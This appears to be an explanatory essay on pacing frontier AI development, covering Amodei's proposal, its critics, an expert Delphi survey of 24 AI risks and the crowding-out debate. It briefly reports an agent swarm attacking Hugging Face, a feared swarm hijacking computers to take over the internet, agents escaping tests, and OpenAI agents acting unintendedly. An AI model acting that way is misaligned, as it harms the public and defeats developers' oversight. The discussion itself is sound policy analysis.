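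Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that institutions or safety research can keep up with AI at its present speed of development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents would do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

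Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to spend enough time on safeguards, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

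Amodei relies on learning from current systems as much as Altman does. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, but he worries that they won't have finished when the next ones arrive.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the industry should police itself and why anyone should trust the head of the company that is winning the race. Amodei can answer that he wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory for every leading company. But he also promises in his essay that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, which is what a critic would expect the head of the leading company to want.

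Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests another objection. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, the remedy is to take them, and slowing everyone down is a roundabout way of doing that. Amodei would presumably reply that companies in a race skip precautions. The two sides disagree less here than their reputations suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want to control the pace of frontier AI development, through standards for how companies are run.

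Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Altman and Musk backed the call for a slowdown, and Altman said companies could start without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition rules, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But Trump rejected the idea, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development (Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

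Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by late November. Amodei's definition of pacing allows for that, which makes it hard to tell a slowdown from business as usual. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested measuring the pace by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If every company published that score, outsiders could compare how fast the underlying models were improving, but they still couldn't tell whether the safeguards were improving as fast.

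### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Acting early is problematic because people can use a harm nobody has seen to justify almost any rule. In a July 2024 essay that they list in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. But some rules do much less harm than others if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A duty to report agents that escape from tests would waste some staff time, while a ban on training new models would forfeit whatever good those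 models might have done. Weak evidence can therefore justify the reporting duty without justifying the ban, even if nobody can give a precise probability.

### Harm that never becomes a disaster

Amodei and Altman both have identifiable failures in mind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many smaller harms, such as manipulation and the loss of trust, could also lead to catastrophe. They could build up and weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

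Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies have to take some account of ordinary people because they need people's work, spending and consent. Strikes, consumer choices and votes could lose their force as AI replaces human labour and judgment, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

One objection is that societies have coped with slow changes before, and that people would notice their lives getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the means of correction would be weakening at the same time, so people who can no longer strike or vote effectively may see the problem and be unable to fix it. The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. Chatbots may well be doing slow and widespread harm, yet nobody has shown that such harms are adding up to a collapse. The theory is also difficult to test, because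 any small harm might contribute to the collapse it describes.

### What 272 experts expect

Where there is no track record, researchers can ask experts for their judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

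The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let experts volunteer. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by nomination, 163 (20%) took part. Experts judged the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

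Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each of 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers adapted the severity levels from CSET's AI harm framework and later work. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

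These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

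The severity scores are too close to rank the five. The chances of catastrophe differ more, and pragmatic efforts would cut most of those chances by roughly half. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a new regulator and another a few voluntary promises. Even with those efforts, five of the 24 risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality but not false information.

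The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by September 2030 if nothing changes, and the other six at least 5%. These minimums add up to 2.1, so by the experts' estimates the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is at least two. The sum doesn't give the chance that at least one will, because the risks overlap and one event could set off several.

The total is so high partly because the bar for catastrophe is lower than it sounds. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach that bar in five years, if the experts counted cumulative losses. The researchers raised the bar from $10 billion after a pilot study because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

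### What expert judgment can't establish

The panel's experts agreed most about who is vulnerable and who should act. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. When each expert could name three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%.

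The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range shows how much the average might vary with another panel of the same kind, but it doesn't measure whether such panels are right. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and they may worry most about the risk they study. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did.

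So the study is decent evidence that many informed people take these dangers seriously, but it does little to show that any particular danger has a one-in-five chance of happening. It also can't show which remedies would work, because the researchers didn't ask. The experts answered before the agent intrusions of 2026 and might answer differently now.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present ones?

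The Delphi results also show how a scale can influence priorities. Overreliance and unsafe use, probably the category closest to the harms in the chatbot lawsuits, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. An official who funded research by severity score alone would put overreliance near the bottom of the list. The scale had no category for psychological harm, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns it doesn't fully capture.

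Some critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is hurting now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

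That is good evidence against crowding out in public opinion. It's weaker evidence about legislatures and companies, because a survey participant can easily worry about two things, while a committee has limited time. In 2025, California's legislators passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. The lawsuits over suicides also didn't stop OpenAI from pausing some of its training in August, after its agents had behaved in ways it didn't intend. These are only examples, and cases of crowding out, such as a bill that never got a hearing, would be harder to find.

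Inside companies, work on today's harms and work on catastrophic ones compete for staff and computing power. Altman said in August that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Whether this was good for vulnerable ChatGPT users depends on how OpenAI would otherwise have used that computing power. Some safety work, such as keeping an earlier model ready to restore, helps with both kinds of harm. Other work, such as a virology test, won't help a depressed teenager. If a team can't finish the tests for both kinds of harm before a launch, it will probably start with the dangers for which its company has promised not to release an unsafe model, which at OpenAI are the catastrophic ones.
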